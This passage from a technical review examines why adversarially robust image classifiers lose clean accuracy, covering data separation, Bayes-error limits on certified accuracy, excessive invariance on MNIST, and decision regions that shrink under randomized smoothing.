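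A sample from the weak-feature model would pass the same test, even though accuracy in that model must fall at a radius of 0.2. Robustness at that radius requires inputs with different labels to be only 0.4 apart in $\ell_\infty$. Among 50,000 inputs with 1,000 noisy features each, the closest such pair would be roughly 3 apart, because two inputs nearly always differ a great deal in at least one feature. Yang and colleagues correctly say that the distribution behind the model is not separated, since its bell curves extend indefinitely. But a large gap between sampled inputs with different labels does not show whether the distribution is separated.

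The measurements also don't show whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust at large radii. The MNIST separation is too small to cover a radius of 0.4, which some certified networks target. The CIFAR-10 separation of 0.212 in $\ell_\infty$ is also a lower bound on the $\ell_2$ separation, because the $\ell_2$ norm is never smaller than the $\ell_\infty$ norm. This bound covers $\ell_2$ radii up to half that distance, 0.106, while smoothing methods are compared at radii of 0.5 to 2. The true $\ell_2$ separation is probably much larger, but these measurements don't give it.

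Even on separated data, a classifier that makes mistakes can have a higher average distance than one that makes none. Suppose four inputs lie on a line, with an A at 0, a B at 0.2, an A at 0.4 and a B at 2.4. A classifier with boundaries at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 gets all four right, with distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.9. Their average is 0.55, the highest possible here without mistakes. A classifier with a single boundary at 1.4 misclassifies the B at 0.2, which counts as a distance of 0. The other distances are 1.4, 1.0 and 1.0, so the average rises to 0.85. Capping every distance at 0.1 would remove this incentive to make mistakes, since the averages would become 0.1 for the first classifier and 0.075 for the second.

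Yang and colleagues' training experiments support their explanation better than the separation measurements do. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 99.8% accuracy on clean training images and about 93.5% on attacked ones. On test images, these figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The network could fit the training images accurately and robustly, at least against this attack, but that performance did not carry over to new images.

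Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation, improved TRADES on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% clean accuracy and from 54.4% to 62.4% accuracy under attack. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy among the robust methods was 86.4% with dropout, more than seven points below ordinary training.

Network size also affects how much accuracy falls. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the strongest TRADES setting lowered a small network's clean accuracy from 99.2% to 97.5%, and the network's training accuracy was no better. A larger network lost no accuracy, with 99.6% after TRADES and 99.5% after ordinary training.

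Tsipras and colleagues' results complicate the account based on generalisation. On MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images. As the training set grew, this advantage disappeared, and the robust networks eventually became less accurate than ordinary ones. If a shortage of data were the only cause, adding data should reduce the loss of accuracy. But the experiments were limited to the size of existing datasets, so a much larger training set could still close the gap.

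### Overlapping classes

Some images could belong to more than one class, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes. Its error rate is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that requiring robustness increases this error, because each input's label is extended to all points within $\epsilon$, which blurs the classes into each other. They prove that the Bayes error of the blurred data is never lower than that of the original data.

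Suppose class A fills the interval from 0 to 1 and class B the interval from 1 to 2, with inputs spread evenly. The classes don't overlap, so the Bayes error is zero. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, blurring mixes the classes between 0.9 and 1.1 and raises the Bayes error to 2.5%. The unavoidable robust error is 10%, because inputs within 0.1 of the boundary can be pushed across it. If class B started at 1.2 instead, accuracy and robustness would not conflict, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' theorem.

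Clean accuracy doesn't fall in this example, because a boundary at 1 gives the lowest robust error and also classifies every clean input correctly. A limit on certified accuracy therefore need not lower clean accuracy. Clean accuracy falls when blurring changes which class is more likely at some point. Zhang and Sun observed this on Chan, an artificial dataset with fine detail, where a blur of 0.15 reversed which class was more likely in the central region. A classifier that suits the blurred data misclassifies most of the original inputs there. The Bayes error rose from 5.4% to 9.7% on Chan, but only from 8.5% to 9.2% on Moons, a smoother artificial dataset.

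The limit is most credible on the Moons dataset, because a formula gives the dataset's exact distribution. Zhang and Sun calculated that certified accuracy on Moons can't exceed 85.7%. A network with certified training reached 84.2%. Its clean accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 91.2% after ordinary training.

For CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255, Zhang and Sun put the limit on certified robust accuracy at 67.5%, not far above the best published result they cited, 62.8%. The true distribution of CIFAR-10 images is unknown, so they estimated it with kernel density estimation, which replaces each image with a small cloud of probability and adds up the clouds. With 6,000 images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the width of the clouds probably strongly affects how much the classes seem to overlap. The estimated Bayes error without blurring was at most 5.2%, so most of the 32.5% unavoidable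 robust error comes from blurring these clouds.

Later results cast doubt on the limit. Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and its robust accuracy would be 69.3% if half of its undecided images were robust. Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained network still classified 72.4% of images correctly under attack at the same radius. If the limit is right, about one in 15 of those images must have a perturbation within that radius that changes the classification but that the attack missed.

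The limit also seems to conflict with the separation of 0.212 in CIFAR-10, which is 27 times the radius of 2/255. Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression lose information, and that people in a relabelling project disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images. Such disagreement limits accuracy on new images, but each test image has one fixed label. Because the images are separated, some classifier can match all those labels robustly, but this doesn't mean that anyone could find it from the training images.

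This kind of limit is weaker if a classifier has to withstand most perturbations in a ball instead of all of them. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) gives a lower limit on the error of such classifiers that equals the limit for full robustness in a much smaller ball.

### Balls that contain another class

A perturbation can also be large enough to change what an image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. A classifier that still labels the image a 3 is robust by the usual definition but wrong. They call this failure excessive invariance.

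They tested it on MNIST, using a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.4. At that radius an attacker can lighten black pixels to 0.4 and darken white ones to 0.6, which leaves little contrast. The experiment had three steps:

1. For each of 100 random test images, an algorithm looked for the closest training image of another class, after small rotations and shifts that keep its label.
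2. It changed the test image towards this target, within the permitted radius. In a second version, people designed the changes by hand.
3. A group of people labelled the results. A change counted as successful if more than 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Radius | New label, algorithm | New label, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At radius 0.4, the certified network agreed with people on 60% of the algorithm's images and 12% of the handmade ones. People kept the original label for 63% and 12% of these images, respectively, so the agreement rates are close to what one would expect from a network that keeps its original answer. The certificates were valid, but many guaranteed the wrong label for the altered image.

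The results at radius 0.3 also weaken the argument from separation. The closest MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, yet people gave a different label to about a fifth of the images after they were altered by at most 0.3. The images that people can recognise as digits lie closer together than the images in the dataset.

Tramèr and colleagues report that the labels from more robust networks differed more often from the labels people chose, and that even networks trained for radii below 0.1 did worse on these images than undefended networks. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had reported the same tendency with 40 human evaluators.

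None of these failures lowers clean accuracy on the MNIST test set, because the altered images aren't in it. They would lower accuracy on a broader collection that included both the original and the altered digit, since a classifier that gives the whole ball one label must get one of the two wrong. An average distance also counts in full the part of a radius that extends past the point where the true label changes.

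The problem is probably smaller for photographs at the radii certified so far. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an $\ell_2$ change of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, a change of 22. The ImageNet certificates in the smoothing experiments reach radii of about 3. These are only two examples, and a smaller change might also alter the label.

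A better measure of distance would avoid the conflict, but it is hard to build. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if a measure always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, a nearest-neighbour classifier could use it to label every image correctly. Building such a measure would therefore solve the classification task.

### Regions that shrink under noise

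Randomized smoothing can move the decision boundary even when the vote shares are exact. If the base classifier's boundary is flat, noise added to a point on it falls equally on both sides, so the smoothed boundary stays in the same place. But if one class occupies a narrow region, noise can push points out of it on either side, so the region shrinks.

Suppose the base classifier returns B on an interval of width $w$ and A everywhere else. At the centre of the interval, B's share of the votes is

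$$2\Phi\left(\frac{w}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

When $w$ is less than $1.35\sigma$, this is below one half and the smoothed classifier never returns B. With $w = 1$, B's interval shrinks to 0.93 when $\sigma = 0.5$ and disappears when $\sigma = 1$.

Training on noisy copies can shrink the region a second time. Suppose B is the correct label on an interval of width 1, A is correct elsewhere, and the training inputs lie evenly along the line. Near the edges of B's interval, more than half of the noisy copies come from inputs with label A. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the most accurate base classifier for noisy copies therefore returns B only on an interval of width 0.93, and smoothing reduces this width to 0.84. The final classifier gets 16% of B's inputs wrong and none of A's, so overall accuracy barely changes if B is rare.

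A different base classifier could prevent the loss. If it returned B on an interval 1.05 wide, the smoothed classifier would be right everywhere. With $\sigma = 1$, the base interval would have to be 1.52 wide. B would then get only 55% of the votes at its centre, which gives a certified radius of 0.14, although the boundary is 0.5 away.

Corners also shrink, and they shrink more in higher dimensions. Suppose B's region has $k$ flat sides that meet at right angles. At a point that is a distance $a$ from each side, B's share of the votes is $\Phi(a/\sigma)^k$. For this share to reach one half, $a$ must be $0.54\sigma$ with two sides, $1.5\sigma$ with ten and $2.5\sigma$ with 100. A class whose region has such corners therefore loses part of that region to the surrounding classes. How much this contributes to the losses on real images depends on the shapes of their decision regions, which can't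 be inferred from these examples.

### A joint bound on error and radius

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* takes a more optimistic approach by bounding error and radius together. Its classifier adds Gaussian noise to both the input and the network's weights, then returns the most frequent label. The main theorem bounds the error on new inputs under every $\ell_2$ perturbation within a certain radius. The bound is the training error, counting an answer as correct only if it wins by a margin of $\gamma$, plus a term for the difference between training data and new data.

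That extra term and the radius both depend on the spectral norms of the weight matrices. A spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Jin, Yi and Huang, who proved the theorem, therefore add a training penalty that keeps these norms small, aiming to improve both accuracy on new data and certified robustness.

The theorem assumes two labels, inputs of bounded length, independent training examples from the same source as the new inputs, and a ReLU network whose layers all have the same width. For convenience, the weight noise and input noise have the same variance. The noise must be weak enough that, with probability at least one half, it changes each of the network's outputs by less than $\gamma/8$ on every permitted input.

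The theorem doesn't assume that the classes are separated, so it also covers data such as narrow alternating stripes, where an accurate classifier can't have a large radius. Smaller norms can also raise the training error in the bound. In a ReLU network without constant terms, halving the weights of one layer leaves every decision unchanged but halves every difference between the scores, so the correct class leads by the fixed margin $\gamma$ on fewer training inputs. The theorem identifies a quantity that affects both error and radius, but it doesn't prove that reducing this quantity preserves accuracy.
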